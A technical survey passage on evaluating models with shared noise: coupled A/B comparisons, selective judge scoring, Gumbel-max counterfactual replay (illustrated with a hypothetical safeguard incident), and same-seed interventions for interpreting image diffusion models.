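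Judges that only choose between two replies do not give scores to average. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical judge who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, as in rock-paper-scissors. If two models each produce the three replies equally often, one way of pairing their replies makes the second model win every time and another makes it lose every time. A team that uses such a judge must decide which pairing it cares about before collecting data.

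The experiment with real models showed a milder effect than the constructed example. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran six Llama models on 500 user questions, ten times each, and asked GPT-4o to choose the better reply or declare a tie. Shared noise produced 24% more ties than independent draws in comparisons between the largest model and its 8-bit copy. The six average win rates were in the same order in both designs. The only change in the ranking was that the largest model and its 8-bit copy were statistically tied for first with independent draws (0.386 and 0.383) but not with shared noise (0.367 and 0.356).

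### Coupling whole replies

Sharing noise token by token can produce different replies from two models even when their distributions of whole replies are close. Suppose a reply consists of 100 independent choices between two tokens, and an edit raises the probability of the first token from 0.50 to 0.51 at every step. With shared noise, the replies with and without the edit agree on 99% of tokens on average, but only about 37% of whole replies match. The total variation distance between the distributions of whole replies is only about 0.08, so a maximal coupling of whole replies would make about 92% of them match.

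The gap arises because the edit makes some tokens in a reply more likely and others less likely, and these changes mostly cancel out over the whole reply. With token-by-token sharing, the two replies can diverge at any token, whereas with whole-reply coupling, a single draw determines whether they match, based on the total change.

Zhang and colleagues apply the keep-or-redraw procedure described above to complete replies. They generate a reply with the original model and calculate its probability under both models. The program keeps this reply for the updated model with a probability equal to the updated model's probability divided by the original's, or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise, it generates new replies with the updated model until it accepts one, favouring replies that the update made more likely. Running both models from the same seed does not have this effect. The method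 requires the models' token probabilities and some extra generation.

With three or more models, it may be impossible to couple every pair maximally at once. Suppose one model answers A or B with equal probability, another B or C, and a third A or C. Any two can be coupled so that they agree half the time. But all three can never give the same answer, so at most one pair can agree on any draw. The three rates of agreement therefore cannot add up to more than 1, whereas coupling every pair maximally would require a total of 1.5.

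*Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) avoids this problem by arranging the models in a tree and maximally coupling each model only to its parent, which is always possible because a tree has no loops. When a child's question and answer match its parent's, the two share a single judgement, so the number of judgements in each round is 1 plus the number of links where parent and child differ. The tree can be a star, with every model attached to the current one, or it can link each model to those most similar to it.

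Wen tested the method on 12 models from RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two replies, and on six combinations of model and prompt format from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the same number of judgements, linking similar models reduced the median variance of the estimated differences by about 67% on RewardBench and 31% on MMLU-Pro. These reductions are relative to a design that draws separate questions for each model. Most benchmarks already give every model the same questions, so the advantage over ordinary practice is probably smaller. The models chose their answers deterministically, so the experiments did not test how well the method handles sampling noise.

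### Replies that need no score

Identical replies can also save money when a paid judge or a person scores them. If both arms give the same reply, its score cancels out of the difference, so there is no need to score it. Zhang and colleagues use this in a method called contrast-aware feedback acquisition. Before any scoring, the program calculates how much each distinct reply contributes to the requested comparison and sends the judge only those with a non-zero contribution. If a base model and three updates all give the same reply, plain scoring takes four judgements, a cache of past scores reduces that to one, and this method needs none.

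The team also has to tell the program whether it wants a standard error. Suppose the first arm replies A on one draw and B on the next, while the second arm replies B and then A. The average difference in score is zero whatever scores A and B receive, but calculating the spread of the differences requires both scores.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared two small models with three lightly trained updates of each, using 32 prompts and 64 draws, which gave 8,192 replies per model family. The table shows how many distinct replies still needed a score. It also shows the typical standard error of the estimated gains, on the judge's scale from 1 to 10.

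| How the replies were coupled | Qwen: replies to score | Qwen: standard error | SmolLM2: replies to score | SmolLM2: standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent draws | 8,133 | 0.031 | 8,192 | 0.030 |
| Shared token noise | 5,170 | 0.019 | 1,850 | 0.011 |
| Whole replies, star | 1,191 | 0.010 | 203 | 0.004 |
| Whole replies, tree | 917 | 0.011 | 192 | 0.005 |

For the Qwen models, independent sampling would need nearly three times as many draws to match the precision of shared token noise, and nearly ten times as many to match that of the star. However, the updates were extremely small, with eight training steps at a very low learning rate.

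A second, more realistic experiment used a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning for 250 steps. The researchers compared the original model with versions saved after 10, 50 and 250 steps, on 128 prompts with 16 draws each. The star with selective scoring cost $2.02 per comparison, against $2.29 for independent sampling with a cache, and its standard error was about a quarter smaller than that of independent sampling. Shared token noise with selective scoring cost $2.24, and its standard error was 12% to 17% smaller than that of independent sampling.

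The headline saving is larger, at 46% to 51%. To reach a standard error of 0.04, the star needed eight draws per prompt and independent sampling needed 16. Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.04 threshold after the runs and tested only 4, 8 and 16 draws, so the figure is approximate.

Selective scoring loses most of its benefit as training moves the model away from the original. On the star's replies, it removed 60% to 80% of the judgements left after caching when the comparison was with step 10, but only 6% to 7% when it was with step 250. A safety team may also want to know how harmful the original model was, not just how much an edit reduced harm. Selective scoring then removes no judgements, because calculating the original model's average score requires a score for every distinct reply.

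## What one observed output would have been under an intervention

Suppose an operator mistakenly left off one of a deployed model's safeguards, and the model gave a user instructions for making a poison. An investigator wants to know whether the model would have produced the same text with the safeguard on. Oberst and Sontag note that medical malpractice law involves a similar question, whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the breach in the standard of care.

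In the previous section's comparisons, the tester chose the noise first and used it in both arms. Here the investigator has only an output, often with no record of the noise that produced it.

### Infer, intervene, replay

Judea Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

1. Infer the noise from the output. Many values usually fit, so the result is a probability distribution over the noise.
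2. Make the change, in this case by switching the safeguard on.
3. Run the changed model on the inferred noise.

Without the first step, the investigator would run the safeguarded model on fresh noise, which gives a forecast for future requests but ignores what happened in this one.

We consider only the first token of the harmful reply, which was "Sure". With the safeguard off, the model gives "Sorry", "That" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With it on, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. We assume for now that the system uses the Gumbel-max sampler, which gives each token a finishing time of −ln(u) divided by the token's probability and picks the token with the shortest time.

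One way to infer the noise is to keep drawing sets of random numbers until "Sure" wins. That takes five attempts on average here, but it would take thousands for a rare token. Hindsight Gumbel sampling, as Ravfogel and colleagues call it, needs only one attempt:

1. Draw a finishing time of −ln(u) for the observed token. The winning time has this distribution whichever token wins.
2. For every other token, draw a new −ln(u), divide it by the token's probability and add the winner's time. We know only that these tokens finished later, and exponential waiting times have no memory, so the extra time is like a fresh one.
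3. Multiply each finishing time by the token's probability to recover its noise value.
4. Divide each noise value by the token's new probability and see which token wins.

| Token | Draw u | Time, safeguard off | Recovered noise | Time, safeguard on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorry | 0.7 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| That | 0.4 | 3.57 | 1.07 | 5.35 |
| Sure | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.02 |

With this noise value, the safeguarded model answers "Sorry", but other noise values that fit the observation can give different answers. Across all the noise values that fit, it answers "Sure" again with probability 0.50, "Sorry" with 0.47 and "That" with 0.03.

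For a whole reply, the program recovers the noise at each token, using the preceding text in the observed reply. The changed model then writes a new reply with the recovered noise, and the program draws fresh noise for any tokens beyond the length of the observed reply. This requires the model's token probabilities, so someone who has only the text cannot do it.

### Samplers with the same probabilities and different counterfactuals

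The answer of 0.50 depends on the sampler. Oberst and Sontag show the problem with the line method. Their example has four possible outcomes, and an intervention changes the probabilities as follows:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the outcomes lie along the line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the draw was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the intervention, outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the result would have been 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the draw was in the same range, but outcome 4 now covers 0.25 to 0.75, so the result would have been 4. If outcome 2 comes first, the result would still have been 2.

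The order does not affect how often each outcome occurs, with or without the intervention, so no amount of data on those frequencies can show which of the three counterfactuals is right.

The poison example has the same problem. Each row of this table gives the probability of the safeguarded model's first token, given that the unsafeguarded model produced "Sure":

| Sampler | Sure | Sorry | That |
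| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel-max | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Line, in the order Sorry, That, Sure | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Line, in the order Sorry, Sure, That | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent draws in the two arms | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Depending on the row, the safeguard would have prevented the observed token with a probability of 0.50, 0.90 or 1.

### Two arguments for the Gumbel-max sampler

Oberst and Sontag found it especially odd that the first ordering turned a 2 into a 3, because the intervention left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged and lowered that of outcome 3. To rule this out, they proposed counterfactual stability, under which an outcome can change only to one whose probability the intervention multiplied by a larger factor. In their example, a 2 can stay a 2 or become a 4. The Gumbel-max sampler, which they proved satisfies this condition, keeps a 2 unchanged with probability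 0.77.

In the poison example, the safeguard halves the probability of "Sure", a larger proportional fall than for either other token, so under stability no other token can turn into "Sure" when the safeguard is switched on. Every draw that gives "Sure" with the safeguard on therefore also gives it with the safeguard off. Those draws are 0.1 of the total, out of the 0.2 that gave "Sure" originally, so any stable sampler gives the answer 0.50. But stability doesn't determine which token would have replaced "Sure". The probability of "That" could be anything from 0 to 0.50, which matters if "That" tends to begin a partly harmful answer.

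Ravfogel and colleagues add an argument for the Gumbel-max sampler from the theory of choice. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a person choosing between options as giving each option a fixed value plus random noise and picking the highest total. If there are at least three options and the noise values are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise produces the exponential formula that language models use for their probabilities. Anyone who accepts Thurstone's model for a language model must therefore accept the Gumbel-max sampler.

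Ravfogel and colleagues call this "an appeal to precedent", and the precedent concerns human choices. It is a reason to prefer Gumbel noise among samplers that add noise to each score and take the highest, but it is not evidence that a particular server uses such a sampler. That depends on the server's code.

In experiments by Chatzi and colleagues (2024), the Gumbel-max sampler produced counterfactual texts closer to the originals than the line method did. This closeness makes the results easier to read, but it is not evidence of what a system with a different sampler would have written.

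### Other mechanisms and what all of them agree on

Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any other sampler was stable for every set of probabilities. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, answered this by calculating the lowest and highest values of a counterfactual probability across all mechanisms that fit the known probabilities. The two values still differed when they allowed only stable mechanisms, so more than one stable mechanism must exist.

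They also question whether stability captures what people want from it. In their example, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose an untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows a "bad" outcome under treatment, because the probability of "better" fell while that of "bad" stayed the same. The Gumbel-max sampler gives this outcome a probability of 6%, although the doctors' knowledge rules it out.

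Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, object to a different feature of the Gumbel-max sampler. Suppose outcomes A, B and C had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and B occurred. Under the intervention, the probabilities would be 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max sampler puts the counterfactual probability of C at 0.65. Lally and colleagues argue that it should not exceed 0.6, because C could have occurred the first time and did not. If A is likewise limited to 0.4, the counterfactual probabilities must be exactly 0.4 and 0.6, since they sum to 1. With no assumptions, the probability of C could be anything from 0 to 1.

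Another approach is to choose the mechanism for its usefulness. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, built a family of samplers that includes Gumbel-max and trained its members to reduce the variance of an estimated difference between two arms. In one test, the variance was 0.83 with independent draws, 0.91 with the line method, 0.50 with Gumbel-max and 0.21 with the best trained sampler. The lower variance is a good reason to use the trained sampler to estimate an average effect, which is the same under every sampler, but it isn't evidence of what would have happened in one past case. Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can confirm or reject the choice of mechanism.

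Bounds avoid the choice and are sometimes narrow enough to be useful. Haugh and Singal consider a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for regular scans. A court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. The two case histories are invented, but Haugh and Singal based the probabilities in their model on real data.

In one history, the woman had a clear scan, then no scans, and died undiagnosed. The probability that scans would have saved her was above 0.85 under every mechanism, and its upper and lower bounds were at most about 10 percentage points apart. The gap fell to about 5 points when stability was required, and to about 1 point when the requirement was instead that earlier detection never makes a patient worse off.

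In the other history, doctors found the cancer and started treatment shortly before she died. Treated patients in the model have about a 1% chance of dying within six months, compared with about 15% for untreated patients at the same stage, so her death suggests an unusually aggressive cancer. The lower bound was close to 0, and the range was wide unless Haugh and Singal added one of the two assumptions. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) also makes both assumptions optional and recommends them only where they suit the case.

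Bounds on single tokens are unlikely to help with text, because a reply may have hundreds of tokens and Lally and colleagues warn that wide bounds quickly compound over many steps. But the investigator can treat the whole reply as one outcome, harmful or harmless, and estimate the harm rate for this prompt with the safeguard on and off. If the safeguard cuts the rate from 20% to 1%, at most one in twenty of the draws that led to harm without it could still do so with it. The probability that it would have prevented the incident is then at least 95%, whatever the sampler. If it cuts the rate only to 15%, the lower bound is 25%, and the investigator needs to know more about the sampler.

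### Logged noise and assumed samplers

If the operator kept the sampler's code and a log of the noise, the investigator can run the safeguarded model on the logged noise to find the reply the deployed system would have given with the safeguard, without having to infer it. The investigator should first check the log by replaying the original model, which should reproduce the harmful text exactly. Each draw must also serve the same purpose in both runs, and the arithmetic must be repeatable (see the section on seeds).

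Sometimes the operator knows which sampler was used but did not save the noise. If the sampler was Gumbel-max, the hindsight method gives the correct probability. The probability of 0.50 in the poison example is then uncertain only because the investigator doesn't know the draws, and with a logged seed the investigator could have replaced it with a definite yes or no.

If nobody knows which sampler the system used, or if the text did not come from a program at all, the investigator has to choose a sampler afterwards, and the 0.50 depends on that choice. Other samplers with the same output probabilities give 0.90 or 1, so reporting 0.50 alone would be misleading. Giving the bounds and stating the assumption behind any narrower answer would be more honest.

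We can use the log to determine what this system would have done on this occasion, but the harm rates are a better basis for deciding whether the safeguard is worth having. With the line method, reordering the vocabulary could change the answer we get from the log, even though users would see each token as often as before.

### What edits did to individual sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues used hindsight sampling to look for side effects of several interventions on two language models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. They used an editing method called MEMIT to change where GPT2-XL located the Louvre, from Paris to Rome, and koalas, from Australia to New Zealand. Other interventions shifted a model's internal activations to make it more truthful or to change the gender of the people it wrote about. They also tested instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

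For each pair of models, the original model continued the first five words of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, adding at most 25 tokens to each. Ravfogel and colleagues then inferred the noise behind each continuation and ran the changed model with the same noise. Few of the sentences had anything to do with the Louvre or koalas, so a perfectly targeted edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged.

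The two fact edits had the smallest effects, with an edit distance of 10–15% between the original and counterfactual sentences. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, here as a share of the length. Instruction tuning produced some more obvious changes, such as turning an Egyptian weightlifter into an Egyptian squash player.

Ravfogel and colleagues drew the original sentences with an ordinary sampling function and did not save the noise. This makes little difference to the overall results, because inferring Gumbel noise from a model's own random output gives the same distribution of pairs as running both models on the same Gumbel noise from the start. But each counterfactual sentence is one of many that fit the original, so it is not necessarily the sentence that the edited model would have produced.

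They conclude that even narrow edits have considerable unwanted effects. But some of the 10–15% must come from the way text diverges after a single different token, and by a rough calculation this could account for most of it. Suppose an edit changes the token on 1% of steps, and all the text after the first change counts as different. About 22% of 25-token sentences would then contain a change, and on average 12% of the text would differ. If the reported 10–15% is a median rather than a mean, the edit would have to change about 3% of tokens. Both rates, 1% and 3%, are somewhat too low, because even unrelated continuations share some letters or words.

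An edit that changes one to three tokens in a hundred on unrelated subjects has a side effect, but a much smaller one than "10–15% of the text" suggests. The 10–15% figure would also grow with longer sentences, even if the edit stayed the same. A more direct measure would give both models the original sentence and compare their probabilities for each next token, so that one changed token could not alter later ones. A placebo edit of the same size would show how much of the divergence would occur with any edit that size.

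In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues tested sentences that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. They collected 75 sentences in which the original model mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, and replayed them through the edited model. Rome replaced Paris in 54.6% of the counterfactuals, and the rest still placed the Louvre in Paris. The edit's success rate on fresh noise would probably be at least as high, because all 75 sentences came from noise that had led to "Paris" in the original model.

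Other details changed as well. In one original, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian was involved in founding it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues offer two explanations: the edit may have had side effects, or the model may associate certain details with certain cities. One could test this by writing "Rome" into the original model's sentence by hand and letting that model continue on the same noise. If a pope still appears, the cause is the word "Rome" and not a side effect of the edit.

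### Replay as a tool

A replay can be useful even when nobody believes its answer. Oberst and Sontag used replays to find faults in a computer-generated policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients and fitted a model to the records, deliberately leaving out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one used to treat the patients, although the new policy was much worse.

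About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the replays, would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag suggest that doctors review such cases. In the case they present, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The prediction of survival was wrong, but it gave a reason to check the patient's record, which revealed the fault.

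*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to help teach writing. An exemplary answer may be so unlike a student's own work that the student can't see how to apply it, so the program rewrites the student's text to reach a chosen score while staying close to the original. It infers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise. A setting called β multiplies the noise, and higher values keep the rewrite closer to the original.

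They tested the program on summaries by school students and essays by university students learning English. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1. Score agreement, which compares the target score with an automated judge's score, ranges from −1 to 1.

| | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: score agreement | Essays: similarity | Essays: score agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model without replay | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
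| Trained model with replay | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Replay made the rewrites of the summaries more similar, with little loss in how well they matched the target score. It more than doubled similarity for the essays, but those rewrites matched the target score much less well.

Four people with experience teaching English compared the program's rewrites of summaries with those of a model simply told to make minimal edits. Excluding ties, they judged the program's version closer to the original in 62% of cases, but they did not find it significantly more useful overall. When they judged it closer, they preferred it for teaching in 75% of the cases where they had a preference, though this does not show that the similarity was the reason.

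Two features of the program would be unacceptable in an investigation, though neither matters much if the rewrite helps the student. The program set β to 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for the essays. With fresh noise, those settings would amount to sampling at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05, so the replay does not preserve the model's ordinary output probabilities. It also infers the noise with a shortcut that does not give exactly the right distribution. McNichols and colleagues say that their results are counterfactuals under a stand-in model, not under the real process of student writing, which includes planning and revision.

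## Fixed initial noise in the interpretation of image diffusion models

Researchers who study image diffusion models seldom have to infer the noise behind an image, because they choose the seed. To find out what part of a network does, they compare images generated from the same initial noise before and after changing that part. Suppose a green dress turns red while the woman wearing it and the street behind her look the same. This pair alone shows that the change affected the dress's colour with that initial noise, which is not enough to establish that the part controls the dress's colour in general, although it may seem to.

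### Why the two images usually match

Fixing the initial noise is useful because a small change to the network often produces a similar picture. A diffusion model adjusts continuous numbers rather than choosing between tokens as a language model does. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, slightly different activations lead to a slightly different adjustment at each step, often small enough for objects to stay where they were. The random draws also stay matched between runs, because the size of the noise array fixes their number and each one belongs to a particular place in the picture.

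The same noise can even produce similar images from networks trained separately. In an experiment reported in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers trained two kinds of network separately on each of two sets of 30,000 faces with no images in common. From the same noise, with a deterministic sampler, all the networks produced visually similar faces. Much of the similarity comes from simple statistics that the two sets share, the average value of each pixel and how pixels vary together. When the researchers split the data so that these statistics differed, the images were much less similar.

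*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports a limit to this agreement between networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photos. The networks produced similar faces when they started from heavy noise, but their outputs diverged when they denoised images that had only a little noise. Networks that produce similar overall images may therefore still handle fine detail differently.

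If networks with no training images in common can turn the same noise into similar faces, an unchanged layout after an edit is weak evidence that the edit was precise.

When a sampler adds noise at every step, the initial noise may hardly affect the image. In tests on a small face model, *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) measured the similarity between images on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. The average was 0.91 when two runs shared the added noise and 0.02 when they did not. Among runs that shared the added noise, also sharing the initial noise raised the similarity only from 0.89 to 0.93.

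### How much of an image the seed decides

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* combined 40 objects with 22 modifiers, such as "wooden" and "shiny", and generated each combination from 1,024 seeds. For a given seed, an object's position, size and depth stayed much the same whatever the modifier. Seeds also affected image quality, as measured by FID, which compares a set of generated images with real photos (lower is better). The best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The ranking of seeds stayed largely the same on new prompts.

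Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, compared how much the seed and the prompt affect an image. For each of 1,000 prompts, they changed either the seed or one style modifier (a phrase such as "cinematic lighting") and measured how far the new image was from the original. The table gives the approximate median distances.

| Measure of difference | Modifier changed | Seed changed |
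| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared difference between compressed images | 0.25 | 1 |
| LPIPS (how different the images look) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| CLIP distance (how different their content is) | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Changing the seed had the larger effect on all three measures. If an intervention is about as strong as one style modifier, a single pair of images from different seeds will mostly show the effect of the seeds.

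The noise also has to match almost exactly. Mächtle and colleagues found that the modifier mattered more than the mismatch in noise only when the average squared difference between the two noise arrays was below about 0.1. Unrelated arrays have an average squared difference of 2. If the altered noise keeps its usual variance, the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 with the original.

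### From a pair of images to a component's function

The reasoning from a same-seed pair to the function of a component has three steps:

1. The two runs differed only in the intervention.
2. So the intervention caused the difference between these two images.
3. So the component controls the concept that changed.

The first claim requires the same prompt, initial noise, added noise, hardware and batch size. If all of these match, a single pair is enough to establish the second claim.

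The third claim does not follow, because any disturbance of that size might have changed the dress, or the intervention might work on only one noise array in fifty. To support a claim about function, a researcher needs pairs from many noise arrays and prompts, random directions of the same size for comparison, and an explanation for the cases where nothing happens.

### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

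An early attempt to assign functions to components shows that the last step can easily fail. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion. Each test had three runs. The clean run used an ordinary caption, such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh". The corrupted run added random noise to the numbers representing "Van Gogh", so that the style disappeared. The restored run repeated the corrupted run but replaced one layer's activations with those from the clean run at every denoising step. If the style came back, the layer counted as causal for style.

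The experiments used 168 captions about objects, 560 about styles and 560 about colours, and scored each restored image by how well it matched its caption. Many layers of the image network could restore an attribute, but in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, only the first self-attention layer could. Editing that layer removed styles and updated facts, while editing the other self-attention layers did not. The edits are better evidence about the layer than the restored images are, because they test a prediction.

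The effect of restoring a layer is the restored image's score minus the corrupted image's score. Basu and colleagues used only the restored score, since the corrupted image is the same for every layer. This is enough to rank layers for one caption, but they also applied a fixed threshold across captions, which they had set using ten prompts per attribute. If the corrupted run for "A photo of oven in kitchen" still shows an oven, because kitchens often have one, almost every layer will seem to restore it.

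The findings did not carry over to two later models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single causal layer in the text encoders of either model. They proposed another method, LocoGen, which changes the prompt given to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers, the layers where the prompt enters the image network. For example, most layers might receive the name of an artist, while the chosen ones receive only "in the style of painting". LocoGen makes one altered image per prompt for each candidate group of layers and averages the scores over prompts.

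In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoGen removed a style by changing the prompt in just two cross-attention layers, although causal tracing had found most such layers unimportant. Causal tracing tests whether one layer can restore the style by itself, while LocoGen tests whether changing the prompt at a few layers is enough to remove it. A layer can pass one test and fail the other, so the claim that a layer "controls" style is unclear unless the researcher specifies the intervention.

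The results can also depend on the prompt. In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled who appeared as the British monarch started at layer 6, while those for the president of the United States started at layer 12. A researcher who tested only the monarch could have drawn a false conclusion about where the model stores facts, even if every pair of images was a valid comparison.

### Steering with a single feature

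Recent work often intervenes on units smaller than layers, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, a list of numbers that a researcher can add to the activations to strengthen that feature.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, tested whether one such direction can make a requested change, such as turning a green dress red. Their program looks at the image patches that activate each feature most strongly and picks the feature whose patches best match the words "red dress". It can use the whole phrase or first subtract the representation of "green dress", so that the colour counts for more. It then generates the original image, outlines the dress and generates the image again from the same prompt and initial noise. Inside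 the outline, at every step, it adds

strength × typical size of the activations × feature direction

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made up of 100 target attributes with ten prompts each, and uses three seeds. A model called SigLIP 2, which compares images with text, scores how much better the outlined area matches the request than it did before. LPIPS measures the unwanted change elsewhere. These are the averages for one image model, SANA-Sprint, with the dictionary that gave the largest gain:

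| Method | Gain inside the outline | Change outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | 0.0334 | 0.166 |
| Direction computed from a target image | 0.0388 | 0.147 |
| New prompt, same initial noise | 0.0379 | 0.393 |

The single feature achieved 86% of the gain from a direction computed with knowledge of the target image. But the program tried ten strengths for each case and seed and kept the one with the largest gain, so even a useless direction would probably seem to help. If the ten scores were independent and varied around zero with standard deviation s, the best would average about 1.5s. Scores at neighbouring strengths are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller. Putting a random direction through the same selection would measure it, but the steering benchmark does not include one. SigLIP 2 was also used to help choose the features that it later scored.

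Comparing two ways of choosing a feature is safer, because both get ten attempts. Subtracting the original description gave a larger average gain than using the whole phrase, for all 15 dictionaries on each of three image models.

The gain of 0.0334 has a standard deviation of 0.0006 across the three seeds, so the average gain over the whole benchmark is stable. That average does not show whether a feature helps a little in most cases or a lot in a few.

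### A control with the wrong feature

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues does include a control. They tried to remove ten artistic styles by altering one feature for each, using eight subjects and five seeds per style. For each combination of prompt and initial noise, they generated an unmodified image, one with that style's feature altered and one with another style's feature altered. They then used a classifier to test whether the style was still recognisable.

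On SANA-Sprint, the classifier failed to recognise the style in 53.8% of images when the right feature was altered and in 3.5% when a wrong one was. On a second model, Nitro-1-PixArt, the figures were 44.0% and 1.2%. The classifier's miss rates on unmodified images were about the same as with a wrong feature altered, so altering the wrong features had no measurable effect on average.

This is good evidence that the choice of feature matters. But the control, which alters the wrong feature, is not matched in size to the main intervention and may have changed very little. The program alters a feature only where its activation exceeds a threshold, and the watercolour feature, for example, may seldom be active in a mosaic. A change in a random direction, of the same size as the main intervention, would be a stricter test.

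The averages also hide large differences between styles. This table gives the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognised the style, with 40 images per entry:

| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Pencil Drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75% | 2.5% |
| Blossom Season | 70% | 10% |
| Watercolor | 67.5% | 50% |
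| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |

No style on SANA-Sprint is close to the average of 53.8%. The chosen feature removes some styles almost every time and hardly affects others. For Blossom Season on Nitro-1-PixArt, the 10% equals the classifier's error on unmodified images, so the feature had no detectable effect.

### When nothing happens

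The intermediate cases are harder to interpret. Altering the Watercolor feature on SANA-Sprint left the style recognisable in 13 of 40 images. The failures might all involve one or two subjects, which a breakdown by subject would reveal. They might also depend on the noise. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) notes that some initial noise arrays lead to images that fit the prompt even under weak guidance (a setting that pushes the image towards the prompt), while others lead to images that drift from it even under strong guidance.

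A researcher can investigate the failed cases by rerunning them from the same noise with the style left out of the prompt. If the style disappears, the noise did not prevent the change, and the network must have used something besides the altered feature to produce the style from the prompt. If the style remains, the noise itself makes the style likely, as with the seeds that tend to produce greyscale pictures. The researcher should also check that the unmodified image had the style.

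*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that methods for removing concepts from image models generally ignore this dependence on noise. The section on failure rates covers removals that fail on other seeds.

### Features that follow an image through its steps

A feature may matter at one step of generation and not at another. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the combined activations from six points in Stable Diffusion 1.5's generation process. A linear formula can predict about two-thirds of the variation in activations at each later point from the point before. They subtracted the predictable part and trained on the remainder, so that features would describe what was new at each stage.

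To test this, they changed the prompt at a known step. For each of 290 pairs of prompts, such as one describing a cat and one describing a tiger, they generated an image from the first prompt. They then made four more images from the same initial noise, each switching to the second prompt at a different step (9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50). The sampler was deterministic, so the runs were identical until the switch, and the switch caused any later difference.

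The researchers then estimated the time of the switch from the five features that had changed most. They were right for 60% of the 1,160 images (95% interval: 57% to 63%). An autoencoder trained without the subtraction was right 25% of the time, no better than chance. As a check, they also used the second prompt from the start, and the method picked the earliest stage for 260 of the 290 images.

The four switched images in a set share their prompts and noise, so they are not independent. Yeung and colleagues therefore calculated the interval with a bootstrap over prompt pairs. They repeatedly drew 290 pairs at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the result varied. The interval covers variation in prompts and noise together, but because each prompt pair had only one initial noise array, it does not measure how often the method would succeed on one prompt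 pair across many noise arrays.

In this experiment, the researchers intervened by changing the prompt. The result shows that the features respond to the new prompt at the right time, but they may not help cause the resulting change in the image, and the researchers leave their causal role open.

A steering experiment on 296 prompt pairs tests the features more directly. Yeung and colleagues pushed each original image towards the second prompt with directions from nine autoencoder designs, and also with the plain difference between the two sets of activations. A stronger push changes an image more, so they compared the methods at equal distortion, measured by LPIPS. These are the gains in similarity to the second prompt at the higher of two distortion levels:

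| Source of the direction | Gain | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New autoencoder | 0.337 | 0.195 to 0.489 |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | 0.204 | 0.031 to 0.371 |
| No autoencoder | 0.319 | 0.157 to 0.486 |

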